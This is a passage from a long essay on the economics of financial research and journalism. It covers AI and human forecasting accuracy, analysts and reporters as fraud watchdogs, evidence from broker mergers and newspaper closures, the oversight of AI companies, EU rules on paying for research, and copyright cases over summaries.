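Aitchison and colleagues explain the result with an identity from 1994. The squared error of an average of forecasts equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus the variance of those forecasts. The pump maker's five analysts had forecasts from €1.30 to €1.50 in steps of 5 cents, and the company earned €1.46. In cents, their squared errors average 86 and their forecasts have a variance of 50, so the consensus has a squared error of 36, a miss of 6 cents.

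Now suppose they all use the same AI tool and their forecasts bunch together at €1.42, €1.41, €1.40, €1.39 and €1.38. The average analyst now misses by 6 cents instead of 7.6, but the consensus is still €1.40 and still misses by 6 cents.

### AI against human experts in late 2026

AI forecasters have caught up with professional human forecasters on standard questions about world events. The clearest evidence comes from Metaculus tournaments in which the ten best AI systems, or bots, compete with a team of ten professionals on the same new questions. The bots can't copy the professionals' forecasts because they can't see them. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026.

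| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of 0 means the two teams did equally well. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals' summer lead was far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Individual professionals did better than the team scores suggest. They took the top four places when people and bots competed individually, though they held only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

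In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of ten. In the spring, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, and larger ones did worse. The weaker bots in larger teams explain some of this, but the formula also predicts this pattern when errors are highly correlated, because the benefit of extra forecasters runs out quickly.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions, and ForecastBench is the institute's continuously updated test. Seventeen AI entries ranked above superforecasters on questions that software generates from data series, such as economic statistics. On prediction-market questions, where judgement matters more, a system from Cassi AI was the first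 named system to rank above them.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that AI looked best on data series and that superforecasters led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 in April. Cassi's result has since made that point out of date. Good Judgment's complaint in *Not So Fast* holds up better, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the institute has to extrapolate from them. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new round for the autumn.

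The tournaments reflect the questions that people like to ask. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what would happen to the pump maker's sales if its competitor closed a plant. Experts told Alexander that AI still trailed the top superforecasters on these questions. Both humans and AI have also underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it has since solved one. Combining their forecasts would not have removed this error, because people and machines shared it.

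None of these competitions tests the work of an analyst who covers a small company. Their questions are about events that journalists write about, so forecasters can find most of the relevant facts by searching.

### Does a human still improve the average?

A human forecaster can improve a combined forecast without being better than the AI, provided that the human makes different mistakes. Suppose the AI's errors have a variance of 1 and the human's typical error is k times as large, with a correlation of 0.4 between them. The simple average of the two forecasts has a variance of

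(1 + k² + 0.8k)/4

If the human's typical error is 25% larger than the AI's, the variance of the combined forecast is 0.89, which is 11% lower than the AI's alone. Adding a second AI model as good as the first, with errors correlated at 0.77, would give almost the same gain. If the human's typical error is twice the AI's, the variance rises to 1.65 and adding the human makes the forecast worse. Adding the human stops helping once their typical error is about 38% larger than the AI's.

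This helps to explain why studies disagree. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites work by Axel Abels and Tom Lenaerts, who found in 2025 that mixed groups of 2 to 16 people and models beat groups of only people or only models. The models were more accurate individually, but the people were more varied. However, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that in a competition to predict how new ventures would fare, the best human and the best model combined did worse than that model alone, as did every larger group. Individual skill varied widely there, and a simple average fails in that case. The professionals on Metaculus are about as good as the bots, so adding them should still help if their mistakes differ. The published results compare the two teams but do not show how well a combined team would have done.

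The order in which people and AI form their views also matters. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes research in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but made the crowd's combined judgement worse. In the formula, the advice lowered σ² but raised ρ by more than enough to offset the gain. Someone who writes down a forecast before looking at the AI's keeps the AI's errors from influencing it, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) likewise favours combining independent judgements. This is an easy precaution for a broker or fund manager, but analysts short of time may skip it.

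### What AI forecasters take from people

The AI systems in these contests start from a good deal of human work. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current reports, filters them for relevance and combines the forecasts of several models. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring tournament on Metaculus, used two news and research services and a separate web search before forecasting. The Metaculus staff's bots all use a standard prompt with a space for a news summary. The twelve best got that summary from the same service, AskNews, so if AskNews missed or garbled a story, it would mislead all twelve.

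AI forecasters also use human forecasts directly. On ForecastBench's market questions, the systems receive the current market price, which sums up the opinions of people betting their own money. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 did worse than the price they were given, and that none demonstrably beat it. In a 2024 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, seeing the median human forecast improved the accuracy of models of the time by 17% to 28%.

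Spiro gave the three models only the question and a short background, with no news or crowd forecast. Their average squared error was 0.16 to 0.18, against 0.084 for the people on Metaculus. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. After Spiro excluded questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training, the models scored 0.21 to 0.25, barely better than always answering 50%. That comparison is harsh on the models because the excluded questions were ones that all three had answered confidently and correctly. Newer models would also do better. Still, the scores suggest that an AI forecaster's skill depends heavily on recent reporting of the facts.

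If original reporting and analysis shrank, AI would probably keep its lead on data series, since statistical offices and stock exchanges would go on publishing. The damage would fall on questions that depend on something a person had to find out, such as whether the pump maker's order book is full. AI forecasters would have to answer these from the company's own guidance, which would make each forecast less accurate (raising σ²) and the forecasts more alike (raising ρ). If σ² rose to 1.2 and ρ to 0.4, the variance of a nine-forecaster consensus would go from 0.289 to 0.56.

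Nobody has yet observed this among European analysts. In their draft, Fang and colleagues found no consistent change in how widely these analysts disagreed in the first year after the rule, but the data come from before analysts had language models. Disagreement is also an imperfect guide, because forecasts bunch together when forecasters rely on one source, and an investor could easily mistake that for confidence.

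The human forecasts that AI systems copy could also become less independent. If people on prediction markets increasingly follow AI, the prices that AI systems use will partly reflect other AI systems' earlier forecasts. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared and found no significant shift towards the models' views beyond what the facts justified. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it compared forecasts from before November 2022 with those from early 2023, when few people used these tools. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a competition open to everyone, in August 2026.

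However, an independent fact about the pump maker becomes more valuable when every forecaster relies on the same guidance, just as research becomes profitable again in Grossman and Stiglitz's model once too few people pay for it. A hedge fund would then have good reason to send someone to the factory, but no reason to publish what that person found. The public forecasts would therefore keep the shared error, and readers would learn of it only when the share price moved.

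## Analysts and specialist reporters as watchdogs

When an analyst stops publishing, readers lose her scrutiny of company managers as well as her forecasts. She questions managers on earnings calls, compares their answers with the accounts and warns investors if something looks wrong. Journalists and regulators can then follow up her doubts. Managers who expect such questions may also behave better, in which case she has no misconduct to report.

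Measures of forecast accuracy can even count against an analyst who does this well. Suppose the pump maker records next year's sales early and reports €1.50 per share when it really earned €1.10. An analyst who believed the company and forecast €1.50 has an error of zero, while one who saw through the accounts and forecast €1.10 has an error of 40 cents. That error stays on her record unless somebody proves her right.

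### Who exposes corporate fraud

For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales collected shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004 against American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They excluded dismissed cases and settlements below $3 million, which left 216. These are alleged frauds, because companies almost never admit guilt when they settle.

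The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to identify who started the exposure. For the energy company Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower. Share prices fell by an average of about 20% around the dates they chose, which suggests they usually identified the right moment.

The company's own board or managers revealed the problem in 64 cases. Other people, including employees acting on their own, exposed the remaining 152:

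| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Share weighted by penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Media | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator | 6.6% | 5.7% |
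| Clients, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 11.2% | 7.6% |

Analysts and the media together exposed 27% of these frauds, or 39% when frauds with larger penalties are given more weight. Auditors and the SEC, whose job is to check companies' accounts, exposed 17%.

The counts involve some judgement. Short sellers rarely identify themselves, so the researchers credited them whenever bets against a company had been unusually heavy beforehand. This moved three cases from analysts and two from the media to short sellers. Some reporters may have had secret tips from employees. The sample contains only frauds that came to light, so it cannot show how many others the prospect of an analyst's questions prevented.

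Of the 20 cases the media exposed, ten appeared in the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal. Another four appeared in trade publications that few outsiders read: Chemical Reporter, Daily Electricity Reporter, Cancer Letter and Inside Radio. Four cases are too few to support a general rule, but they suggest that a reporter who covers one industry can notice things a general newspaper misses.

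The press mostly exposes big frauds. The median penalty was $145.5 million in the cases the press uncovered and $37.3 million in those analysts uncovered, according to the online appendix to Dyck and colleagues' paper. If analysts stopped covering medium-sized companies, journalists would probably not replace them.

### What watchdogs get for their trouble

Dyck and colleagues also examined what happened to people who exposed fraud. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client, compared with about 15% of auditors at companies where an outsider exposed it. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their responsibilities.

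Reporters did better, with only one of 17 having moved to a lesser job three years later, against about a quarter of comparable colleagues. Three-quarters of the journalists had put their names to the story, and AI summaries may do harm here that would not show up in advertising figures. If readers learn of a fraud from an AI answer that does not name the reporter, she gets less of the recognition that made the work worthwhile. Her colleagues and future employers would still know who broke a scandal as large as Enron, but they might not know who broke a story in Inside Radio.

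A publication also needs enough money to resist pressure. When Fortune was preparing its first critical article on Enron, the company's chief executive called the reporter unethical, and three executives flew to New York and tried, unsuccessfully, to change her editors' minds. Dyck and colleagues suggest that established publications may be able to withstand such pressure because they have many advertisers. This is one reason to worry about a trade publication that has lost a third of its income and depends on the companies it covers for the rest.

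### When a company loses an analyst

Well-run companies may attract more analysts, so comparing companies that have many analysts with those that have few reveals little about what analysts achieve. Economists avoid this problem by studying broker mergers. If two brokers that both cover the pump maker merge, the combined firm needs only one of the two analysts, and the other leaves for reasons unrelated to the pump maker.

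In *Competition and Bias*, Hong and Kacperczyk (2010) studied 15 such mergers between 1980 and 2005. They measured optimism as forecast minus actual earnings per share, divided by the previous year's share price, and compared the affected companies with others of similar size, valuation, recent returns and coverage. The average affected company lost one of its 21 analysts, and the average forecast became more optimistic by 0.13% of the share price. For the pump maker, whose shares trade at €20, that is 2.6 cents per share.

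The average hides a much larger effect at companies with few analysts:

| Analysts before the merger | Increase in optimism, % of share price | Equivalent for a €20 share |
|---|---|---|
| Five or fewer | 0.78% | 15.6 cents |
| Six to 20 | 0.17% | 3.4 cents |
| More than 20 | 0.03% (not significant) | 0.6 cents |

Analysts at other brokers also became more optimistic, by 0.11% of the share price, so the result cannot be due only to merged brokers keeping the more optimistic of their two analysts. The remaining analysts changed what they published because they had one fewer rival.

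Analysts have reasons to flatter companies, which can give them access to managers and give their employers investment banking business. Hong and Kacperczyk offer two reasons why competition among analysts limits this. A company that wants to suppress bad news has to keep every analyst happy, which is harder when there are more of them. A larger group is also more likely to include an independent analyst, whom the company cannot win over. For example, if each analyst has a 10% chance of being independent, a group of five has a 41% chance of including at least one who is, and losing one analyst cuts that chance to 34%. With 21 analysts, losing one only cuts it from 89% to 88%.

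Their example is Meredith Whitney, whose 2007 warning about Citigroup led analysts at other banks to report the same bad news. More than twenty analysts covered the bank, and she worked for a small broker. They mention that, anecdotally, analysts who disagree with the consensus tend to come from such firms. Dyck and colleagues found the opposite among the 20 analysts they could trace. Sixty percent worked for a top-tier investment bank, compared with 38% of the other analysts covering the same companies, and half were already in Institutional Investor's annual ranking of the best analysts, compared with 10% of the others. The sample is small, but it is better evidence than anecdotes. The finding is also mildly reassuring, because brokers have recently been cutting mid-level analysts and keeping senior ones.

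Analysts also restrain credit rating agencies. Fong, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Do Security Analysts Discipline Credit Rating Agencies?*, found that credit ratings became more optimistic when companies lost analysts for reasons unrelated to the companies themselves. An agency has a harder time giving a company's debt a high rating when several analysts are publishing pessimistic forecasts of the company's earnings.

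### What managers do with less scrutiny

Chen, Harford and Lin (2014), in *Do Analysts Matter for Governance?*, looked at managers' behaviour. They used 46 broker closures and mergers between 2000 and 2010, which affected 1,340 American companies, and compared the year before each event with the year after. After a company lost an analyst:

- investors valued an extra dollar in its bank account 33 cents less, presumably because they expected managers to waste more of it;
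- its chief executive's pay rose by about 10.8% relative to similar companies;
- its share price reacted worse to the takeovers it announced, by 1.3 percentage points, and the chance of a negative reaction rose by 9 points; and
- its managers did more to manipulate reported earnings.

The effects on cash, pay and takeovers came mainly from companies that had few analysts to begin with (about five on average in the test of cash) and from industries with little competition. This fits the idea that analysts restrain managers, because an analyst's questions should matter most where managers face few other checks. The value of cash did not change at similar companies that had not lost an analyst in this way.

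The size of the effects is less certain than their direction. The 33 cents is about a sixth of the earlier value, which implies that investors had valued an extra dollar at about $2, and that seems high. The rise in pay may not be purely self-enrichment. Chen and colleagues found that new share options increased, and these tie an executive's later wealth to the share price, so boards may have been using them to replace some of the lost scrutiny.

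Companies also choose more flattering numbers when fewer people check them. Many publish a customised profit figure that leaves out costs they consider unusual, such as closing a factory. *Analysts’ role in shaping non-GAAP reporting* reports that after brokers dropped coverage, managers published such figures more often and became more aggressive in choosing what to leave out. The effect was stronger when the lost analyst was more able. This is a reason for caution about the extra guidance that European companies issued after 2018, since some of the people who might have challenged it had left.

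Private investors can replace some of the scrutiny. Chen, Kelly and Wu, in *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency*, found that hedge funds gathered more information on companies that lost analysts through broker closures, and that this limited the damage to market efficiency. But whether a fund publicizes what it finds depends on its position. A fund that has bet against the pump maker gains if everyone hears about the false accounts, which is why short sellers do well in the fraud data, while a fund that owns the shares would rather sell them before the news gets out.

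### Why unbundling had a different effect

Broker mergers and the 2018 rule both reduced the number of analysts, but mergers made forecasts more flattering, while individual forecasts became more accurate after the rule. The main reason is probably that the analysts who remained after a merger had one fewer rival and were paid by their clients as before, while those who remained after 2018 had to compete for clients who could stop paying. Guo and Mota attribute the better forecasts to this competition.

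The rule also removed analysts from different kinds of companies. Guo and Mota found that the analyst losses were concentrated among large companies, where Hong and Kacperczyk's results suggest that losing one analyst makes little difference. This explanation is weaker if Fang and colleagues are right that smaller companies lost more.

Research can also become more accurate and less independent at once. Hong and Kacperczyk measured the direction of forecast errors, while the main result for 2018 concerns their size. Lang and colleagues suspected that analysts were trying to please managers after the rule. If the pump maker will earn €1.46, a forecast of €1.44 is very accurate and also lets its managers announce that they beat expectations. Economists have mostly studied coverage, accuracy and trading after 2018. Until someone repeats the tests of pay, takeovers and earnings manipulation,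 the improvement in accuracy is weak evidence that oversight continued after the rule.

An asset manager that runs AI on licensed research still chooses whom to pay, as managers did after 2018, and it might well keep paying an analyst who asks awkward questions. But it pays for research that helps its own funds. Her questions may also protect the pump maker's staff, suppliers and other shareholders, who don't contribute to her salary.

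Public AI summaries look more like the broker mergers. They can take away a publisher's income even when no customer has judged its work poor, and the remaining writers then have fewer rivals, while their readers are no more demanding than before. The comparison is imperfect because a merger removes one analyst without affecting the others' pay, while public summaries could reduce everyone's income at once.

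AI could also give analysts a new competitor. Jame, Markov and Wolfe studied Estimize, an open website that collects short-term earnings forecasts from the public. When Estimize began covering a company, professional analysts' short-term forecasts became less biased and more accurate. Bias fell most for companies where few analysts competed and for those where the Estimize forecasts were good.

An AI model that makes its own forecasts might have the same effect as Estimize, since it does not need access to a company's management. A summary of analysts' reports would not, because it adds no new opinion. Estimize also had no effect on longer-term forecasts or recommendations, which is where doubts about whether a company is honest or well run would appear.

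In the fraud data, employees and auditors mostly learned of frauds from inside the company, whereas analysts and short sellers often had to work through financial reports and industry trends. Software might help with that reading, since a model can read every footnote of every filing, including those of companies no analyst follows. It is less likely to replace industry regulators, who can legally demand documents, or employees who know that the figures are false.

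### When a town loses its newspaper

Local newspapers question officials much as analysts question managers. *Financing dies in darkness?* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020) estimated the value of this scrutiny from the interest American local governments pay on their bonds. Lenders want a higher rate if they think a government wastes money or if they know little about it.

The study covers 204 closures between 1996 and 2015 in counties with no more than three daily newspapers. It counts a newspaper that cut back to fewer than four issues a week as closed, though the results are similar without these cases. Starting three years after a closure, interest rates on new bonds were about 0.055 percentage points higher. For bonds repaid from a particular project's income, which officials can more easily misuse, the increase was 0.106 points.

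On an average bond issue of $65 million lasting about ten years, an extra 0.055 percentage points costs roughly $360,000. The paper's headline figure of $650,000 assumes an increase of 0.1 points, close to the estimate for counties with few newspapers. *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs*, by the campaign group Rebuild Local News, builds on this research to reach its national total. That total depends on the assumption that these closures are a guide to today's shortages.

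A declining local economy could both close a newspaper and worry lenders, so Gao and colleagues tested for this. Rates rose by 0.073 points more in counties that lost a newspaper than in neighbouring counties of similar population that had one. Counties with many newspapers saw no significant change when they lost one, which matches what Hong and Kacperczyk found for companies with many analysts. The researchers also studied closures linked to the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising from newspapers and so made closures more likely for reasons unrelated to local government. These closures raised rates by 0.04 to 0.06 points.

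After a closure, local governments also employed about four more people per 1,000 residents, and the county's deficit rose by about $53 per resident. Some of the new employees may have been useful, but lenders evidently did not think these changes made the bonds safer.

Bell, a poor suburb of Los Angeles with about 37,000 people, shows how far officials can go without local reporters watching them. Its local newspaper closed in the late 1990s. In 2010 Los Angeles Times reporters discovered that the town manager, who had started on $72,000 in 1993, was earning $787,637 a year. The police chief earned 50% more than the police chief of Los Angeles. Prosecutors charged eight officials. Residents had tried for years to interest the media, but the reporters who could have helped had too many other towns to cover.

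Online news did not make up for the newspaper closures. The closures had about the same effect on interest rates in states with high and low internet use, and Gao and colleagues note that most online outlets passed on news without producing it. The data end in 2015, before AI answers, but AI answers also pass on news.

The closed newspapers had also funded their scrutiny by bundling it with other coverage. In most of the years before closing, they published an average of about 150 articles a year on local government budgets and about 750 that mentioned football. Readers who bought the paper for the football helped to pay for the reporter at the council meeting. An AI service that answers questions about football could therefore threaten council reporting even if it never summarises it.

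Relying on advertising can also discourage newspapers from criticizing companies. Gao and colleagues cite research by Shapira and Zingales on the chemical company DuPont, the largest employer in its area, whose pollution the local press played down. They argue that newspapers can cover local governments more freely because governments are seldom an important source of their income.

### Who watches AI companies

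AI companies have few watchdogs of the traditional kind. OpenAI and Anthropic grew up as private companies, so they had no listed shares for analysts to rate and no earnings calls on which to face questions. Analysts do cover Google and Microsoft, but mainly to forecast their profits. Much of the independent scrutiny therefore comes from organisations with other sources of income:

| Who does the work | Main source of money | Effect of a free AI summary |
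|---|---|---|
| Non-profit evaluators and research institutes, such as METR and Epoch AI | Donations and grants | No subscriptions to lose, and more people may learn the findings |
| Government bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute | Taxes | No subscriptions to lose |
| Specialist press, such as The Information | Subscriptions | Readers may cancel |

An evaluator that publishes its tests for free wants people to repeat the results, so an AI summary is more like publicity than theft. The evaluator could still suffer if AI answers leave out its name, since donors want evidence that people use the work they fund. Its income is also only as independent as its donors, and an evaluator with two large donors could lose half its budget if one changed its priorities.

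Some of the money comes from the companies under scrutiny. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models, and Epoch AI disclosed this only after publishing the test in November 2024. The payment does not mean the test was unfair, but readers could not take it into account before the disclosure. Evaluators also depend on companies for access to models before release. An evaluator who fears losing that access has the same problem as an analyst who fears the pump maker's managers will stop returning her calls.

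Grants can therefore protect some of the scrutiny from AI summaries, but they do not pay for all of it. An evaluator mostly tests what a company lets it see. Finding out that a company ignored the results, or never ran a test it had promised, usually takes an employee who talks and a reporter who has spent years learning whom to call. Employees exposed more of the corporate frauds than any other group, but more than a third of those employees concealed their identity. Such employees need a reporter to talk to, and in the specialist press, subscriptions pay for that reporter.

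## Ways to keep original analysis paid for

Someone has to pay for an analyst to visit a pump factory before a fund manager or a chatbot can use what she finds. Until 2018 savers paid, through commissions they could not see. Since then fund managers have mostly paid from their own profits. European lawmakers have now allowed payment through commissions again and written rules for research paid for by the company it covers. Brokers and publishers also hope to charge when machines read their work. It matters who pays because a payer can put pressure on the analyst or lose interest in her work.

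### Europe goes back to joint payments

The EU began to retreat from unbundling in 2021, when it let managers pay for trading and research together again if the research concerned companies worth no more than €1 billion. Most managers ignored the exemption because they did not want to run two invoicing systems, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *The Long and Winding Road (Back) to Bundling* (2026). Britain's exemption covered companies worth less than £200 million, and the FCA's *Payment Optionality for Investment Research* (2024) reports that few firms used it.

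Hardly anyone used the exemption, so we can't tell from it whether joint payments would have increased coverage. EU lawmakers still cited the continuing decline in research as a reason to go further, and the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2811* (2024) removed the €1 billion limit. Since 6 June 2026, EU managers have been able to pay jointly for research on companies of any size. In Britain, the FCA had already allowed joint payments from 1 August 2024, after a government-commissioned review concluded in 2023 that unbundling had harmed the supply of research. The FCA's *Investment research payment optionality for fund managers* (2025) extended the option to fund managers in May 2025.

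Joint payments usually go through a commission sharing agreement. The broker that carries out a trade keeps part of the commission as its fee and sets the rest aside for research. On the €10 million purchase in the earlier example, it would keep €5,000 and set aside €10,000. The manager then tells the broker how to divide the research money among providers, which can include firms that do no trading. At that rate, a manager with a research budget of €1 million would cover it after €1 billion of trades.

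The old conflict of interest returns with the money. As A-Team Insight's *MiFID II Research Reforms Put Joint Payments Back on the Buy-Side Agenda* (2026) explains, a manager could send trades to a broker with useful research even if another broker would have traded better. Savers bear the cost of that choice. Britain and the EU have set different safeguards against it:

| | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|
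| Research budget | Managers must set one at least yearly, according to need and not trading volume | Managers need one only if they use a separate research account |
| What clients learn | The manager's approach, the main types of research and provider, and the cost | Whether payments are joint or separate, and the manager's policy; the total cost once a year on request, if the manager knows it |
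| Checks on value | At least yearly, including whether charges are reasonable | Yearly, using "robust quality criteria" |

The EU's lack of a budget rule is a serious gap, because the research charge can rise again whenever a fund trades more. The phrase "if the manager knows it" is another gap, because it gives managers a reason not to ask their brokers for the figure.

Better Finance, a federation representing savers and individual investors, criticised the draft EU rules on similar grounds in its *Feedback on the Draft Delegated Directive amending MiFID II* (2025). It warned that joint payments could become the standard model and that savers might unknowingly subsidise research through inflated trading fees. It wanted managers to estimate how much of each joint fee paid for research, so that clients could compare prices between firms. It also asked for proof that research payments had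 not influenced the choice of broker, and for a later review of whether small companies had gained any coverage.

The European Commission decided that the yearly quality check was enough. Its *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) .../... amending Delegated Directive (EU) 2017/593* (2026) also notes that ESMA had already rejected, as too burdensome, a duty to compare research from different providers. Better Finance had the stronger case on the fee estimate, because British managers already have to identify the cost of research within joint payments, which suggests that the calculation is feasible.

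The FCA is less sure than either side in this argument that payment rules have a large effect on coverage. It found some evidence that coverage had declined in Britain but less that the 2018 rule was the cause, and it expected joint payments to have a neutral or slightly positive effect on how well the market works. That caution fits the studies of the 2018 rule, in which coverage fell far less than spending. It may also be too late to undo some of the damage. McCann FitzGerald point out that experienced analysts have left the industry and that managers have built their own research teams, which new money for brokers won't automatically reverse.

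### A switch that large managers have not made

Managers have predicted a much larger move to joint payments than they have made. Markets Media's *MiFID II Reversal As Europe Moves Back To CSAs* (2025) reports a July 2025 survey by Substantive Research of 40 of the largest asset managers, in which 87% predicted that clients would fund at least half of all research budgets within two years. The share who expected clients to fund a majority had risen from 7% to 52%. A later survey, reported in The TRADE's *Buy-side will move increasingly to client-funded research in 2026, report reveals*, put the start of the shift in the second quarter of 2026. In April, Mondo Visione's *New Survey Shows US Investment Research Budgets Recover Post-MiFID II* (2026) reported that Substantive Research now expected it to start in the second half of the year.

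Carrodus (2026), who runs Substantive Research, writes that by the summer some smaller managers had switched but no large one had. He says a group of large managers have prepared for the change but are each waiting for someone else to go first. His report of slow uptake is more credible than the forecasts were, because his firm sells data on research prices and he admits that vendors like his have a reputation for exaggerating changes that would help them grow.

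Managers seem to be afraid of how their clients will react. S&P Global's *Joint Payments and the Future of Research Funding* (2026) reports that 57.1% of voters at the company's events named client acceptance as the biggest remaining obstacle. The percentages suggest an audience of about 35, so the exact figure means little, but the answer makes sense. Managers have absorbed this cost for pension funds for eight years, and a manager who wants to pass it back to them has to explain what they will get in return.

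Supporters of joint payments point to the US, where clients still pay for research through commissions. Among managers with more than $150 billion in assets, the average American firm spends $8.6 million a year more on research than its European counterpart. Carrodus fears that European managers who pay from their own profits will cut research in the next long downturn while American ones keep buying. But the gap does not show that the extra research is worth having. Under the old system, British managers barely read some of what they bought, and individual forecasts did not get worse when European managers bought less.

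Joint payments would protect analysts' income from AI summaries, much as bundling once protected it from copying. Like bundling, they would also let weak research survive.

It is also unclear how much of the new money would reach analysts. Managers want the FCA to confirm that they can use client commissions to buy AI tools and data as well as research, and Carrodus thinks such guidance could persuade them to switch. If the FCA agrees, savers could end up paying for software that replaces the routine half of an analyst's job, and spending on "research" would rise without making factory visits any easier to fund.

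### When the company pays

The pump maker could also pay for the research about itself. Investors have mostly distrusted such research, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Directive 2014/65/EU* (2026) gives this as the reason it has not developed in the EU. The Commission adopted a code of conduct on 21 May 2026 that is meant to make such research trustworthy. The code took effect on 7 September, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing MiFID II* (2026).

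The main protection is the contract between the company and the research firm. *The EU code of conduct for issuer-sponsored research* (European Commission, 2026) requires the first contract to last at least two years and the company to pay at least half of each year's fee at the start of that year. Suppose the pump maker agrees to pay a research firm €60,000 a year and pays the first €30,000. Three months later, the analyst publishes a "sell". The pump maker cannot end the contract over her conclusion, and it still owes the remaining €90,000. Linklaters (2026) notes that the Commission added this explicit ban to ESMA's draft.

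Other rules deal with subtler kinds of influence:

- The fee cannot depend on the content of the research, and the research firm cannot promise a favourable report.
- The company cannot check a draft that contains a recommendation or a target price, even to correct facts.
- The words "issuer-sponsored research" must appear on every page.
- The report must disclose when the company's payments exceed 5% of the research firm's revenue. For a €60,000 fee, that means any firm with revenue below €1.2 million.
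- A company that pays the full cost must let the public read the research free of charge.

A bank or broker that wants to pass on the research under this label must first get enough information to judge whether the research firm followed the code. Otherwise it has to call the report a marketing communication.

The code delays the pressure on the analyst but doesn't remove it. After two years the pump maker can decline to renew for any reason, and renewals need last only one year. An analyst who has published a "sell" will know this when the next contract comes up, and so will her colleagues who write about other paying companies. A smaller loophole is that a contract may allow early termination if the company repeatedly fails to pay, so an angry company could stop paying to get out of the contract. The research firm could presumably sue for the money, but a small one might prefer not to.

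The code also cannot make a company buy research. Some of the companies that most need outside scrutiny have managers with good reason to avoid it, and a cautious company can choose a lenient research firm. Company-paid research is therefore better at drawing attention to little-known companies than at exposing dishonest ones. The closest evidence, from AIM's advisers, links such coverage to cheaper trading but not to more accurate prices.

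Still, AI summaries threaten this remedy the least, because the pump maker has already paid and wants as many readers as possible. The law even lets companies submit such research to the bodies that collect documents for the EU's planned public database of company information. The danger is that a summary may drop the label showing that the company paid for the research. The code requires analysts to make sure that any journalists they deal with are regularly told about the company's contract, but it sets no similar duty for chatbot makers. When Lee and colleagues had language models condense filings, the summaries tended to lose context. A reader who asks a chatbot about the pump maker might learn that an analyst values the shares at €24 without finding out who paid her.

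### What copyright covers in a summary

Banks have already tried to stop an outsider from giving away their analysts' conclusions. Barclays Capital, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley sued Theflyonthewall.com, a financial news website that published their stock recommendations early each morning, when the banks wanted their own clients to have them first (White & Case, 2011). A federal court in New York awarded the banks damages and restricted the site's publication of the recommendations, but in June 2011 an appeals court overturned the most important part of that judgment.

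The banks had relied on a New York doctrine called "hot news" misappropriation, which can protect costly, time-sensitive information from a competitor who free-rides on it. The appeals court held that federal copyright law overrode the claim. According to Cahill's *Second Circuit Holds Financial Firms' Claim for "Hot News" Misappropriation Preempted* (2011), the judges reasoned that a bank whose analyst's recommendation moves a share price is making news rather than breaking it, and that this gives the bank no right to control who reports it. Foley & Lardner's *Second Circuit Reverses Injunction Against Dissemination of Time-Sensitive Financial Information* (2011) concluded that the doctrine had survived but that future claims under it would be hard to win. The decision binds only some American courts, and the Digital Media Law Project's *Second Circuit Rules* called it narrow and tied to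 its facts.

The banks did keep their win on copyright. The lower court had found that the site infringed by copying passages from some reports, and the site did not contest that finding on appeal. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but not facts, ideas or a bare conclusion such as "buy".

Copyright protects the analyst's wording in the pump report more strongly than her discovery, even though the discovery took a factory visit and a language model can easily replace the wording. An AI summary can give her "buy" rating and €24 target, which anyone may report. A summary that explains in fresh words that she expects 5% growth because the order book is full probably infringes nothing either, although it contains most of what clients pay for. The broker might have a case against a summary that follows the report section by section and echoes its phrasing.

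American courts have spent more time on a different question, whether AI companies may train models on copyrighted work without permission. Dai and colleagues describe two 2025 rulings that reached different conclusions on similar facts. In the case against Anthropic, the judge found that training on books the company had bought was fair use, a legal exception for certain unlicensed copying, but that training on books it had downloaded from pirate sites was not. In the case against Meta, another judge accepted the use of pirated books but noted that the writers who sued might have won with better evidence. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over the pirated copies. The settlement was about how the company got the books, not what it should pay to summarise them.

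In *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, a group of publishers argued that the AI company Cohere's summaries of their articles infringed copyright. In November 2025 a New York judge refused to dismiss that claim because the publishers had plausibly argued that some summaries tracked the originals' expression too closely. Her decision did not settle who was right. Even a victory for the publishers on that ground would resemble the third pump summary, and AI companies could respond by making their models paraphrase more freely.

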